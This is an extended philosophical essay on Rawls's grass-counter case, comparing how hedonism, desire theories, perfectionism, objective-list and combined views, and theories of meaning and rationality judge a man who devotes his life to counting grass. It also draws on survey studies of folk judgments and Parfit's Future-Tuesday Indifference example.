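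Prinzing also points out that perfectionism is compatible with other theories of well-being. If a person is by nature a being with desires, for example, he does well when he gets what he wants. A perfectionist who holds this view of human nature could agree with Rawls and explain why counting is good for the man. Perfectionists need a more specific view of human nature to criticise the counting, usually one that emphasises reason.

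But the grass-counter uses his reason. He has to divide the lawn into strips, keep his place, plan around the mowing and persist for 14 weeks. The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that achievements are valuable because they exercise two capacities, practical rationality and the will. People exercise practical rationality by making good plans to reach their goals, and the will by making an intense effort. By those standards, counting a lawn looks rather impressive. A man who hated counting and did it to win a bet might do even better than the grass-counter, because he would have to force himself to go on.

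Thomas Hurka's version of perfectionism offers a more promising answer. On his account, a person exercises theoretical rationality well by having many true, justified beliefs that are related in complex ways. After 14 weeks the grass-counter has formed millions of beliefs, but each only adds one to the previous count. A botanist who knows how light, water and mowing affect the same lawn may know fewer facts about it, but she can use some of them to explain others.

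This gives counting a low score without assuming that it is worthless, which is what a perfectionist needs. But the complexity of an activity does not always match its worth. If the man recorded the length, angle and nearest neighbours of every blade in a vast cross-referenced index, his beliefs would be extremely complex, yet most critics would think him at least as foolish as before. Sitting with a dying friend takes no great intellect, and few people would call it trivial. A perfectionist can say that it exercises a different capacity, but then complexity is no longer the whole standard.

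Another answer is that he should use his abilities for something harder, but he already does so in his paid work. If exercising one's reason is good whether or not one enjoys it, then the ten hours he spends on mathematics are the best part of his week, and his sister was right to want him to take the chair. This is hard to believe of someone who gets nothing out of mathematics. Some perfectionists avoid this conclusion by adding that one must also enjoy using one's reason. But then they can't recommend mathematics to him, and they still have to explain what is wrong with the one activity he enjoys.

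### Did the perfectionist assume the answer?

Hasko von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success* (2024), argues that perfectionists face a general problem of this kind. Many defend their view by pointing out that it explains a plausible list of goods. They start from the principle that developing and exercising central human capacities is good for us, then say which capacities are central and what it takes to develop and exercise them. If the resulting list includes goods such as knowledge and achievement, that seems to support the principle.

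The argument works only if perfectionists don't consult the list along the way, and von Kriegstein thinks they do. Applied straightforwardly, the principle may not count pleasure as a good, and it may count things that obviously don't matter, such as producing elaborate sweat stains, an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Perfectionists can adjust their account of human nature to exclude sweat stains, but then they can't cite the resulting sensible list as independent evidence for their view.

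Even knowledge and achievement pose a problem, because both require success, which can depend on luck. Von Kriegstein describes two equally outstanding women who apply to the same university in successive years. One gets in, and the other doesn't because the university has set aside more places than usual for rowers that year. Only the first has achieved her goal, but they have exercised their capacities equally well. Similarly, if a groundsman mows the last strip of lawn the night before the grass-counter reaches it, the grass-counter loses his total even though he has counted as carefully as a luckier man.

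Some perfectionists reply that our capacities have built-in goals. George Sher argues that theoretical reason aims at truth, and von Kriegstein finds this convincing. Sher also holds that practical reason aims at basing one's decisions on the weightiest combination of reasons. But we can say that the grass-counter fails to do this only if we already know that he has better reason to do something else, and Rawls's defenders deny that he does.

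Von Kriegstein concludes that perfectionists have to defend their principle directly, though he doesn't claim to have refuted perfectionism. He finds the principle only somewhat plausible, and suspects that few people would conclude that discriminating against outsiders was good for us if we discovered that it was a central human capacity.

Perfectionists could also stop trying to derive what is good from neutral facts about human beings. In *Normative Perfectionism and the Kantian Tradition*, David Brink explores a tradition that starts from an ideal of persons as agents and that he traces to Aristotle, John Stuart Mill and T. H. Green. A perfectionist of this kind openly relies on a value judgment, so pointing this out is no criticism. But it isn't clear that this ideal counts against the grass-counter. He has considered the alternatives carefully and chosen a plan for himself, as we would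 expect a good agent to do.

### Being in touch with something good

Lovett and Riedener (2024), in *The good life as the life in touch with the good*, try to explain well-being without a bare list of goods or a theory of human nature. They start with things that are good in themselves, not only good *for* someone, such as the beauty of a painting. Something is good in this sense if it warrants a positive response, such as awe or admiration, from anybody. On their view, a person's life goes well to the extent that he is in contact with such things.

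They explain contact by what they call manifestation. Petrol is flammable, and when someone lights it, the fire manifests its flammability. In the same way, Leonardo's talent is manifest in the *Last Supper*, and the painting's beauty is manifest in the pleasure of people who appreciate it. Causing something good isn't enough. If a chariot accident in ancient Rome led two of Leonardo's ancestors to meet, whoever caused the accident helped to bring about the painting, but its beauty doesn't make his life any better.

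Lovett and Riedener measure how much contact with a thing benefits someone by multiplying how good the thing is by how intimate the contact is. This explains why the grass-counter's devotion can't make his life go well. Counting is as central to his life as painting was to Leonardo's, but they hold that it has no value in itself, so the benefit is zero however devoted he is. They accept that counting the grass at Harvard may be very difficult, but still think it wouldn't make anyone's life better.

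But Lovett and Riedener also think that finishing an arduous hike is good in itself, because it warrants admiration and shows strength of will and stamina. A hiker on a circular route ends up where she started and leaves nothing lasting behind. If her stamina makes the hike admirable, it is hard to see why 14 weeks of patiently counting grass shouldn't be admirable too. Appealing to the scenery wouldn't help, because they call finishing the hike good. Bradford, whom they cite as taking the opposite view of difficult but pointless activities, can treat the two cases alike. Lovett and Riedener need to explain why only the hike warrants admiration.

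Their theory also allows more good in the grass-counter's life than their remarks about Harvard suggest. They think that pleasure is generally good in itself, so he benefits from *enjoying* the counting even if the counting itself doesn't benefit him. They make an exception for pleasures that a person rightly feels guilty about, such as enjoying trashy television while thinking that one shouldn't, but the grass-counter feels no guilt. And if he delights in the shape and colour of each blade, he may be in contact with beauty for 80 hours a week.

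They also reply to the complaint that their theory ignores a person's own point of view. They say that valuing a good thing is one of the main ways of being in contact with it, so someone who stares at the *Last Supper* and finds it ugly gets nothing from its beauty. This reply works less well for mathematics. An elegant proof would manifest the grass-counter's creativity and rigour even if writing it bored him. So their theory seems to imply that proving theorems would do him some good, although it would probably do more for somebody who cared.

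### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

Parfit ends his appendix by suggesting that hedonists and objectivists may each have seen half of the truth. Hedonists ask whether knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be good for someone who didn't enjoy it and didn't want it to continue. They answer no, and conclude that all the value was in the enjoyment. Parfit points out that this assumes the value of a whole is just the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge could have no value without enjoyment and still add to the value of the two together.

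The combined view holds that it is good for people to have knowledge, love, rational activity and beauty *while* strongly wanting them. Parfit says that either half without the other might have "little or no value". The grass-counter has the strong desire but not a worthwhile object, so his counting would do him a little good if the desire alone has little value, and no good if it has none.

We can illustrate the difference with invented ratings, from 0 to 10, of a person's enthusiasm for an activity and of the activity's worth. On a strict version, we multiply the two ratings and divide by 10, so an activity has no value if either rating is zero. On a more lenient version, we also add a fifth of each rating, so enthusiasm and worth each have a little value on their own.

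| Activity | Enthusiasm | Worth | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting grass, for Rawls's man | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics, for Rawls's man | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics, for someone who loves it | 9 | 7 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

The strict version matches the earlier hybrid view, on which hardly anything he could do would be good for him, and it is just as hard to believe. On the lenient version, his life is much poorer than that of someone who loves mathematics, but he is slightly better off counting than doing mathematics. If we raise the worth of mathematics to 10, because he would be making the great discoveries Parfit had in mind, mathematics scores 2.0, slightly more than counting. The exact numbers don't matter, but the example shows that someone can hold a combined view and still agree with Rawls about what this man should do.

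The strict version also applies to ordinary pleasures, such as popping bubble wrap, humming in the shower and kicking a stone all the way home. If pleasure in a worthless object does nobody any good, these are all a waste, which seems much too severe. A defender could say that small pleasures are worthwhile as rest, or that they become a problem only when someone builds a life around them. But a pleasure that is good for five minutes should still be worth something in the eighth hour if the person enjoys it just as much.

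Heathwood calls the combined view promising but doubts that it fully satisfies the intuition that a person's good must engage him. He doesn't develop the doubt in the guide, but one reason for it may be that the view gives weight to a person's enthusiasm only when he likes the right things. The grass-counter's indifference is enough to make mathematics bad for him, or at least not good, but his enthusiasm isn't enough to make counting good, and he might reasonably ask why the two attitudes are treated differently.

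### Sisyphus gets his wish

The American philosopher Richard Taylor told the most famous story on the other side in *Good and Evil* (1970), a year before Rawls published his. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and it rolls back down every time. Taylor imagines that they also take a perverse pity on him and give him an overwhelming desire to roll stones, so that he spends eternity doing exactly what he wants.

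The rolling achieves as little as it did before, but Sisyphus has gone from torment to fulfilment. Taylor also considers giving him a purpose instead, by letting the stones stay at the top so that he can build a beautiful temple. Taylor thinks this would help less than we expect, because once the temple was finished Sisyphus would have nothing to do but look at it for ever. He concludes that the meaning of a life comes from a person's own interest in what he is doing.

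Like Sisyphus, the grass-counter achieves nothing lasting, because the grass grows back and his totals soon become wrong. He doesn't mind, and if Taylor is right, he has everything he needs for a meaningful life.

The story shows that it matters a great deal whether Sisyphus wants to roll stones, but not that nothing else matters. Someone who holds the combined view can agree that the gods did him a great favour and still think he would be better off if he loved building hospitals. Taylor's argument about the temple is meant to rule this out, but it depends on Sisyphus living for ever. A mortal builder could finish the temple at seventy and enjoy it for the rest of his life, or spend his whole life on it and never have time to get bored.

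In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Susan Wolf gives the best-known reply to views like Taylor's. She holds, in a formula Bruckner quotes, that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Sisyphus is attracted to rolling stones, but rolling stones isn't worth being attracted to, so his life is fulfilling but not meaningful. The same would be true of someone who copies out *War and Peace* by hand, and presumably of someone who counts grass. Wolf's view has the same structure as Parfit's combined view, but it is about meaning.

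This gives a desire theorist a reply. Bruckner says that his theory is about what is good for a person, not about what is good "from the standpoint of a meaningful life". He can therefore agree with Wolf that the grass-counter's life is meaningless and still think that it is going well for the grass-counter. People sometimes seem to separate meaning from well-being. For example, a doctor in a war zone may be leading a very meaningful life while having a terrible time.

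Meaning does seem to affect how well a life goes for the person living it. If someone told you on your deathbed that your life had been pleasant but meaningless, you would probably think it had gone less well for you. The grass-counter, however, might cheerfully agree that his life has no meaning in Wolf's sense. To insist that he is missing something, we have to say that meaning is good even for people who don't want it, and an objectivist will need to defend this claim in the same way as any other item on their list of goods.

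### Telling a contented man that his life is going badly

It seems rude to tell a happy man that his life is bad for him when he has harmed nobody and knows what he is missing. Fletcher points out that part of our discomfort may come from confusing whether something would be good for a person with whether anyone may force it on him. An objectivist can think that the grass-counter would be better off with friends and still defend his right to keep counting.

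That answers the charge of bossiness, but the judgment could still be false. Lovett and Riedener connect well-being with sympathy. It is fitting to pity someone who is doing badly and to be pleased for someone who is doing well. Many of us would feel some of both for the grass-counter. We might be glad that he has found something he loves and sorry that it is only counting grass. A theory that lists several goods can explain this mixture, because he has plenty of pleasure and no friends. A simple desire theory explains it less well, because he is getting what he wants, so its defenders have to say that our pity is misplaced.

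For the man himself, though, the practical disagreement may be quite small. If pleasure is good for him, he would lose 30 hours of it every week by taking the full-time chair, and the achievement would have to be valuable enough to make up for that. An objectivist who cares more about happiness than great mathematics will tell his sister to leave him alone, though one who cares most about the mathematics will still tell him to accept the job.

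Objectivists can give Parfit's man more useful advice, which is to try mathematics. Nothing in Parfit's description rules out his coming to love it, and he might have to give up only one summer of counting to find out whether he would.

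## Which details of the case change the verdict

Advising Rawls's man to try mathematics would not help, because he will never enjoy it however long he tries. Philosophers often mean different people by "the grass-counter" without noting the difference. Rawls's man enjoys counting and can't change. Parfit's man prefers counting to making discoveries that other people could use. Bruckner's man is happy to explain what he sees in counting. The woman on Harvard's lawns has an overriding desire to count, and she may not enjoy it at all. Two philosophers who disagree about the grass-counter might agree about each of these people if they considered them separately.

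### One change at a time

The first row of the table describes Rawls's man, and each later row changes one thing about him. Each verdict is about whether he would be better off spending his life mainly on counting or mainly on mathematics. "Neither" means that neither would be good for him in itself. Unless the table indicates otherwise, he can explain what he enjoys about counting.

| Change to the case | Hedonism | Desire theory | Bruckner | Fletcher's list | Perfectionism | Combined view |
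|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Rawls's man) | Counting | Counting | Counting, if he can explain it | Counting | Mathematics | Counting, narrowly |
| He wants to count but enjoys nothing | Neither | Counting | Counting | Neither, unless a finished lawn is an achievement | Mathematics | Counting, narrowly |
| He could come to love mathematics just as much | Tie | Tie | Tie | Mathematics | Mathematics | Mathematics, easily |
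| He could make great discoveries but wouldn't enjoy them | Counting | Counting | Counting | Counting | Mathematics | Mathematics, narrowly |
| He can't say what he sees in counting | Counting | Counting | Neither | Counting | Mathematics | Counting, narrowly |
| His daughter needs the money he could earn | Counting, unless guilt spoils it | Depends whether he cares | Depends whether he cares | Depends how much virtue counts | Mathematics | Depends whether he cares |

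The perfectionist column never changes because the perfectionist here thinks that exercising one's reason is good whether or not one enjoys it. A perfectionist who also requires enjoyment would give different answers. The combined view here is the lenient version. Its close verdicts depend on the invented ratings in the last section, so someone who holds this view could go either way in those cases.

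### Taking away the pleasure

Rawls's own version is a poor test of the desire theory because the man enjoys counting grass as well as wanting to do it. A hedonist would reach the same verdict from his enjoyment alone. A reader who finds the verdict plausible may therefore be responding to the man's pleasure, so their agreement doesn't show that they accept the desire theory.

We can test whether wanting is enough by imagining that he still longs to count but gets no pleasure from it. Hedonists would say that counting then does nothing for him. Desire theorists disagree. Lukas, who thinks every desire matters to well-being, would give the same verdict as before. Heathwood would have to ask whether the man is still genuinely attracted to counting or merely disposed to keep doing it. Pallies would say that counting has stopped being good for him, since he is no longer disposed to enjoy it.

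People sometimes prefer the less pleasant of two experiences. Parfit mentions Griffin's example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being euphoric and confused. A Preference-Hedonist, who judges experiences by whether the person wants them, should hold that Freud's life went better without painkillers, even though euphoria would have been more pleasant.

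Suppose the grass-counter is dying in similar pain and refuses morphine because it makes him lose count. A desire theorist has to treat the two men alike if their preferences are equally strong and well informed. Yet many people who respect Freud's choice would try, for the grass-counter's sake, to talk him out of his. A desire theorist can reply that we sympathise with Freud because most of us care about thinking clearly and hardly any of us care about grass. That may be right, but the reply is harder to accept when the grass-counter is in agony than when he is enjoying himself in the park.

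### If he could learn to love something else

The case stipulates that nobody can change the man. If a year of lessons would instead make him love mathematics exactly as much as he now loves counting grass, hedonists and desire theorists have to rate the two lives equally good. Objectivists prefer mathematics, because he would have the same pleasure and some worthwhile achievements as well.

If lessons would lead the grass-counter to enjoy mathematics as much as counting, and his theorems would be as useless as his totals, the main difference left between the two lives is that mathematics seems more worthwhile. This makes the comparison fairer than in Rawls's case, where mathematics doesn't interest the man, or in Parfit's, where its usefulness to other people complicates the judgment. A reader who still thinks he should take the lessons for his own sake has a reason to doubt the desire theory,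 while one who thinks it makes no difference has a reason to accept it.

A desire theorist needs some way to weigh a love of mathematics that the man doesn't have yet. Parfit suggests comparing how someone would feel about each choice after making it. He imagines choosing between staying at home to read *King Lear* and going to a party. If he stayed at home and never regretted it, that wouldn't show that he had the better evening, because he might never have regretted the party either. But if he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have read the play, the play gives him the better evening.

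By the same method, a desire theorist can criticise some people who count grass. If a man would be mildly glad of a life spent counting grass but overjoyed by a life in mathematics, he is making a mistake by continuing to count. So the desire theory doesn't have to approve of whatever someone wants now. It can't criticise Rawls's man this way, because he would never be glad to have chosen mathematics.

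Bruckner's view is the only one on which it matters whether the grass-counter can explain why he wants to count grass. Bruckner considers this a strength, and objects that an unrestricted desire theory implies that even a beaker of barn swallow bile would benefit someone who wanted it but couldn't say why. The example seems absurd partly because we imagine the person drinking the bile without pleasure. If he obviously enjoyed drinking it every evening, his inability to explain the desire would seem less important.

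### The best life open to him

The grass-counter has very few good plans to choose from, because he has no other pleasures and no prospect of any. Rawls claims that counting is the best of them, and many objectivists can agree while still regretting that he has nothing better to do. On Fletcher's list, a professor's life would give him very little, while counting at least gives him pleasure.

The best life a person can have may still not be a good life, just as the best room in a village's only hotel may be a bad place to sleep. Rawls accepts this, as his remarks about ideal standards show. He is only ranking the man's options, though people who cite the example often take him to be praising the man.

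The verdict also depends on what a life needs to be good, which isn't obvious. If it only has to be better than no life at all, the grass-counter's life qualifies on any view that gives much weight to pleasure. If it has to contain the main human goods, his life falls short on most lists of those goods, because he has no friends. A desire theorist would judge his life by how much he gets of what he wants, and by that standard it is better than most people's.

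The theories disagree when we compare the grass-counter with someone else. Suppose he has a twin who loves playing the cello as much as he loves counting, spends as many hours on it, and gets as much pleasure from it. On the simple desire theory, the brothers are equally well off. Objectivists think the cellist is better off, and they can think so even though the grass-counter could never have become a cellist.

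The length of a life can also change the verdict. Parfit compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is only just worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. On any theory that only adds up satisfied desires, the endless life eventually comes out better, which Parfit finds unbelievable. In the invented week used in the discussion of Lukas, the grass-counter scored 760 points. If a brilliant and much-loved surgeon scored 3,000 a week for fifty years, the grass-counter would pass her total after a little more than 197 years of counting.

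Parfit expects that he himself would choose the fifty superb years, which gives him another reason to count what a person wants for his life as a whole. But the grass-counter may well choose the lawns, and then this kind of theory gives no reason to object to his two centuries of counting.

### A daughter to support

Suppose the grass-counter has a daughter who needs expensive medical care. He could pay for it by working full time, but he goes on counting. Almost everyone would condemn him, but it doesn't follow that he is making his own life worse.

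For a desire theorist, whether the grass-counter is worse off for neglecting his daughter depends on what he wants. Parfit describes an exile who tried hard to be a good parent and will never hear from his children again. Their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made in bringing them up. On the theory that counts all of a person's desires about his own life, this is bad for him even though he never learns of it, because he failed at something he deeply wanted to do. If the grass-counter wants to be a good father, neglecting his daughter is bad for him in the same way. If he doesn't care about her at all, then on the desire theory neglecting her is no loss to him, though the loss to her is terrible. Someone who accepts Fletcher's list can say that he loses too, because he lacks virtue.

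Parfit imagines a man who would most like to spend his life secretly causing as much pain as he can. His case gets a stronger reaction than counting grass, but it is a less useful test, because our horror on behalf of his victims is hard to set aside when we judge how well *his* life is going.

Heathwood points out that a life can also be good in other ways. It can be useful, as the grass-counter's is to his clients because of the work he doesn't enjoy. It can be admirable, and someone might admire his patience without envying him. It can also be meaningful, though Wolf would deny that his is.

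Meaning may have a different scale from well-being. According to Woodard's *What Good is Meaning in Life?*, people ordinarily think of meaninglessness as the least meaning a life can have. Well-being can fall below zero, since a life of constant pain is worse for someone than no life. So a critic who shows that counting grass is meaningless has shown that it lacks something good, but has not shown that the man is suffering.

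### How people judge lives like his

Most people seem to separate morality from well-being quite easily, except when asked about "a good life". Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, showed 283 people descriptions of two equally cheerful and contented men, one of whom behaved much worse than the other. In one version, the worse man was a plantation owner who ignored the cruel treatment of the people he enslaved, and the other was a doctor. Participants rated how far they agreed that each man was happy, was doing well and led a good life.

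Bad behaviour lowered ratings for being happy by 0.36 standard deviations, for doing well by 0.43, and for leading a good life by 1.02. Most participants thought the wrongdoer was exactly as happy and doing just as well as the other man, and the whole effect on those two ratings came from about a quarter of participants. Kneer and Haybron conclude that when people call a life good, they probably have in mind everything that matters in it, including morality and well-being.

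This is a reason to be wary of arguing that the grass-counter is badly off because he obviously isn't living a good life. The judgment that his life isn't good may be about wasted talent, or about something else that has little to do with his own interests. But the experiment was about wrongdoing, and counting grass wrongs nobody, so we can't tell from its results whether people treat pointlessness the same way.

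Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues (2024), in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, asked about well-being more directly. In their first study, 1,253 people each read one short biography of a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. They then rated how well his life had gone for him, from 1 to 7. The biographies varied one of three things (his happiness, his success or whether he had wanted that career) and kept the other two the same.

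| What varied | Average rating when low | Average rating when high | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 6.68 | 2.82 |
| Success | 5.42 | 6.71 | 1.29 |
| Getting the career he wanted | 5.59 | 6.55 | 0.96 |

One of the unsuccessful Richards is rather like the grass-counter. He loves painting, doesn't care about recognition and has a very happy life, but he is never much good at it and has to earn his living another way. Unsuccessful but happy Richards still averaged 5.42, well above the middle of the scale.

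The second study, with 1,128 people, set happiness against getting what one wants and against success. In one story, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town, goes bowling at weekends and is happy, though she always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she is a famous ballerina in Paris, as she wanted, but is miserable. Across these and similar stories about a doctor and a businesswoman, happy people who hadn't got what they wanted received an average rating of 5.57, compared with 3.71 for unhappy people who had. Happy but unsuccessful people averaged 5.02, compared with 3.89 for successful but unhappy ones. The kind of life described had a large effect on the ratings (partial eta squared 0.25, about a quarter of the variation that the other factors left unexplained).

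These results strengthen the suspicion that the grass-counter's pleasure distorts people's judgments of the case. If people care this much about happiness, many who side with Rawls probably do so because the man is happy. The numbers call for some caution, though, because Bronsteen and colleagues acknowledge that Jenny may have been more thoroughly miserable than she was successful, and that some participants may have thought the question was about happiness. Teaching ballet is also not a trivial way to spend one's life, unlike counting grass.

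Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson (2021) ran six experiments with 2,539 people for *The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life*. Two of the experiments were about people who did senseless things, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. Participants thought that enjoying or feeling fulfilled by such an activity made a life more meaningful. This is closer to Taylor's view of the contented Sisyphus than to Wolf's.

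But it doesn't show that they thought the happy copyist's life was very meaningful, only that they thought it was more meaningful than it would have been without those feelings. In other experiments, a person's feelings and the objective conditions of his life each made a separate difference, and people who felt fulfilled by doing wrong did not count as having meaningful lives. Someone who holds the combined view could accept most of these results.

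Fuhrer and Cova (2022), in *What makes a life meaningful?*, found that people see more meaning in the lives of those who are competent, successful and engaged in valuable and important goals. The grass-counter is competent and usually finishes his lawns, so he has some of these qualities. A second study found that the order of events in a life also matters, as does whether they form a coherent whole. His life is coherent but monotonous, since each lawn is much like the one before.

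### What the surveys can settle

Surveys can show that philosophers are wrong about what everybody thinks. When Kraut and Brink rely on their readers' reactions to icicles and lint, they are partly predicting those reactions, and they could be wrong. Surveys can also show that a philosopher is using a term like "good life" in a sense that most people don't share.

Surveys can't show that most people are right about what makes a life go well. Brown and Potter (2024), in *Integrating the Philosophy and Psychology of Well-Being*, consider it a challenge for this kind of research to explain exactly how psychology can support a philosophical view. Philosophers of well-being ask about a kind of value, while a survey measures what people say about it. Even Rawls's method relies on considered judgments, which survey respondents may not have had time to form after reading a paragraph.

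Philosophers, who have had time to think about the question, lean the other way. In a survey that Bronsteen and colleagues cite, 53 per cent of them accepted an objective list theory, 19 per cent a desire theory and 13 per cent hedonism. The survey doesn't show whether philosophers have seen problems with hedonism that other people miss, whether their training has altered their intuitions, or whether people with unusual intuitions are more likely to take up philosophy.

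A better experiment would give each of four groups a different description of the same man. He would spend his life either counting grass or playing the cello alone, and he would either love doing it or want to do it without enjoying it. Each group would rate how well his life is going for him. If the ratings for grass and the cello were about the same when he enjoyed himself, objectivists could no longer claim that common sense supports their view. If both ratings fell sharply when he didn't, desire theorists would have to stop citing the popularity of Rawls's verdict as support for their theory.

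## Whether a final end can be irrational

Whether counting grass is good for the man may not settle whether he is rational to do it. It would under Rational Egoism, the view that each person has most reason to do whatever would make his own life go best. But most philosophers now reject that view, partly because of cases like the soldier who dies to save his friends. In Parfit's version, which Chappell retells in *Parfit's Ethics*, the soldier is thinking clearly and knows that if he let his friends die, he would feel no remorse and the rest of his life would be well worth living. It is hard to see what is irrational about his choice.

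Parfit also thought egoism was unstable. An egoist thinks people should care about their own pain next year as much as their own pain today, because pain feels just as bad whenever it comes. But pain also feels just as bad whoever has it, and the egoist doesn't conclude that people must care about a stranger's toothache as much as their own.

Someone who thinks the grass-counter's life is going badly still needs another argument to show that the grass-counter is irrational. He might fail at *procedural rationality*, which means being consistent, informed and effective in pursuing one's ends, whatever they are. Or he might be procedurally rational but fail at *substantive rationality*, which means wanting the things there is reason to want.

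### Looking for a mistake

The grass-counter's aims are consistent. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) proposes that a set of attitudes is coherent, roughly, when it is logically possible to satisfy them all together. A man who wanted his total to be even and also wanted it to be odd would fail this test. The grass-counter wants to finish the north lawn by August and to pay his rent, and he can do both.

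Some philosophers ask for more than this. Julia Markovits argued in *Moral Reason* (2014) that a rational person's ends should support one another, and that it is arbitrary to value many unrelated things, such as pomegranates and Parcheesi, without a deeper account of why they matter. In *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, Sobel (2016) replies that "incoherent" can mean either contradictory or merely untidy, and that untidy ends need not be contradictory. The grass-counter hardly needs this defence, because nearly everything he wants has to do with grass, which makes his ends tidier than most people's.

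Another of Markovits's complaints applies better to the grass-counter. She thinks that a person who cared only about stamp collecting would lack humility, because he would be dismissing almost everybody else's sense of what matters. Sobel answers that this is a problem only if the collector thinks that stamps are valuable for everyone and that other people's concerns count for nothing. The collector could instead think that each person's considered concerns give that person reasons. The grass-counter can say the same, and so accept that his neighbour has reason to grow roses.

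The grass-counter has true beliefs, since he knows that his totals are useless. He chooses effective means, as Rawls's principles of rational choice require, by working for the client who pays more. His desire can survive even the repeated and vivid reflection that Brandt recommended, because perhaps no fact about lawns would put him off counting.

Sobel points out that a procedure should bring out what the person really cares about. A stricter procedure designed to exclude counting grass would be no better a test of rationality than a rule that counted only the desires people have on Tuesdays. Nobody would take the Tuesday rule seriously, even though it doesn't assume that any particular thing is good.

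If the man is irrational, then, it must be because of the end itself. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that no end could be irrational. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On his view, preferring to count grass isn't contrary to reason either.

### Reasons that don't come from desires

Parfit sets out the opposite view in *Rationality and Reasons*. He first distinguishes what a person has reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for him to do, which depends on his beliefs about them. If you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational for you to jump into the canal, although you have no reason to. The grass-counter has no false beliefs about counting, so it is rational for him to count if and only if he has reason to.

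On *desire-based* theories, all reasons for acting come from what a person wants, or would want after informed deliberation. On the *value-based* theories that Parfit prefers, reasons come from facts about the thing wanted. The pain of a headache gives you a reason to want it to stop, even if you don't want it to.

Desire-based theories are plausible about means. The grass-counter has a reason to buy a clicker because he wants to keep an accurate tally, and he wants the tally because he wants to count the lawn. But a desire-based theorist can't cite any feature of counting that gives him a reason to want it for its own sake. Parfit doesn't see how a final desire that the man has no reason to have can give him a reason to buy a clicker, and he concludes that such theories are "built on sand". Chappell compares a view with only instrumental reasons to an irrigation system with no water in it.

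A subjectivist will reply that desires are the source of reasons. Every chain of reasons must end somewhere, and Parfit's ends with facts such as the painfulness of pain, which he can't derive from anything further. The regress argument therefore shows where each side's explanation ends, but not which side is right.

Parfit also distinguishes between reasons that come from the thing wanted and reasons that come from having the desire. Either kind may concern what is good in itself or what has good effects.

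| Source of the reason | Good in itself | Good effects |
|---|---|---|
| Counting grass | Little or nothing, unless careful counting has some value | It gives him pleasure |
| Wanting to count grass | Probably nothing | It gives him something to look forward to |

The last entry is less important than it looks. Parfit imagines knowing that he will be tortured tomorrow. Wanting to be tortured would be useful, because he could then look forward to it, but the desire would still be irrational. He would only have a reason to *make* himself want it, if he could. Similarly, a bored night watchman might have a good reason to take a pill that made him love counting grass, but this wouldn't show that counting grass was worth wanting.

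Parfit denies that desires themselves provide reasons, but he accepts that we can have reasons to fulfill them because doing so may be enjoyable and not doing so may be distressing. He also holds that merely liking or disliking a present sensation is neither rational nor irrational, so nobody is mistaken when some people like a sensation that others hate. On Parfit's theory, then, the pleasure Rawls's man takes in counting blades of grass gives him a good reason to do it. The man is open to criticism only if he also wants to count for its own sake, apart from the pleasure, and nothing about counting supports that desire.

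On Parfit's theory, a man who counts grass to prevent earthquakes has a rational desire, even though it rests on an irrational belief. Parfit describes someone who smokes only to protect his health, because a neighbour who smoked lived to be 100. The smoker's belief is irrational, but given that belief, it is rational for him to want to smoke. The desire to count grass is harder to defend in a man who takes no pleasure in it and has no false beliefs about what it achieves.

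### Agony on a Tuesday

In 1984 Parfit used a clearer example than counting grass to show that an end can be irrational. He imagined a man with Future-Tuesday Indifference, who cares about his future suffering in the ordinary way, except when it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the pain on Tuesday will be just as bad and just as much his own, that Tuesday is only a label on the calendar, and that he will regret his choice. Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed the example.

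This man can pass the same tests as the grass-counter. When he books the operation, he could satisfy all the preferences he then has. He has no false beliefs, he may be very efficient at getting the appointment he wants, and reflection doesn't change his mind. Parfit thinks this last fact counts against him. If a hypnotist had given him the preference, he could blame the hypnotist, but if he had arrived at it by thinking calmly about the facts, that would show that he was irrational. Parfit complains that on Brandt's test, being "incurably insane" might be enough to make someone's desires rational.

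Chappell notes that a sophisticated subjectivist can answer this procedurally, by requiring people to avoid arbitrary distinctions. If the man thinks pain is worth avoiding on Mondays, and pain feels no different on Tuesdays, he should want to avoid it then too. This requirement concerns how his desires fit together, so it doesn't imply that any one of them is irrational in itself.

It also seems to treat the grass-counter fairly. He enjoys counting grass in park squares but not in wild meadows, so his choice to ignore the meadows reflects a difference in his experience, even if it may look arbitrary. The man who is indifferent to Tuesdays can't point to such a difference.

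But he could satisfy the requirement by becoming indifferent to agony on every day of the week, which would make him consistent but much worse off. Chappell concludes that the man also has to respond to what pain is like, and no rule about combinations of desires can guarantee that.

This leads to what Parfit called the Agony Argument. Its premise is that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever else they want. Subjectivism about reasons implies that a person who doesn't care about his future agony, and wouldn't care after informed deliberation, has no such reason, so Parfit concludes that subjectivism is false. The argument doesn't depend on anything as unusual as a special attitude to Tuesdays, and Parfit applies the same reasoning to a smoker who is indifferent to her further future.

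### Why grass is different

The man who chooses agony on a Tuesday ignores an excellent reason against his choice. The complaint about counting grass is usually instead that there is little reason to do it. People who call the grass-counter irrational may have either fault in mind, or may mean only that he could be doing something better.

| Charge | What makes it true | A person it fits |
|---|---|---|
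| His end is irrational | There are strong, obvious reasons against it and hardly any for it | The man who prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday |
| No reason supports his end | Nothing counts in its favour, whether or not anything counts against it | A man who wants to count grass but gets nothing out of it |
| His end is permissible but less worthwhile than another | There is something to be said for it, and more to be said for something else | A man who enjoys counting grass and would enjoy medicine just as much |

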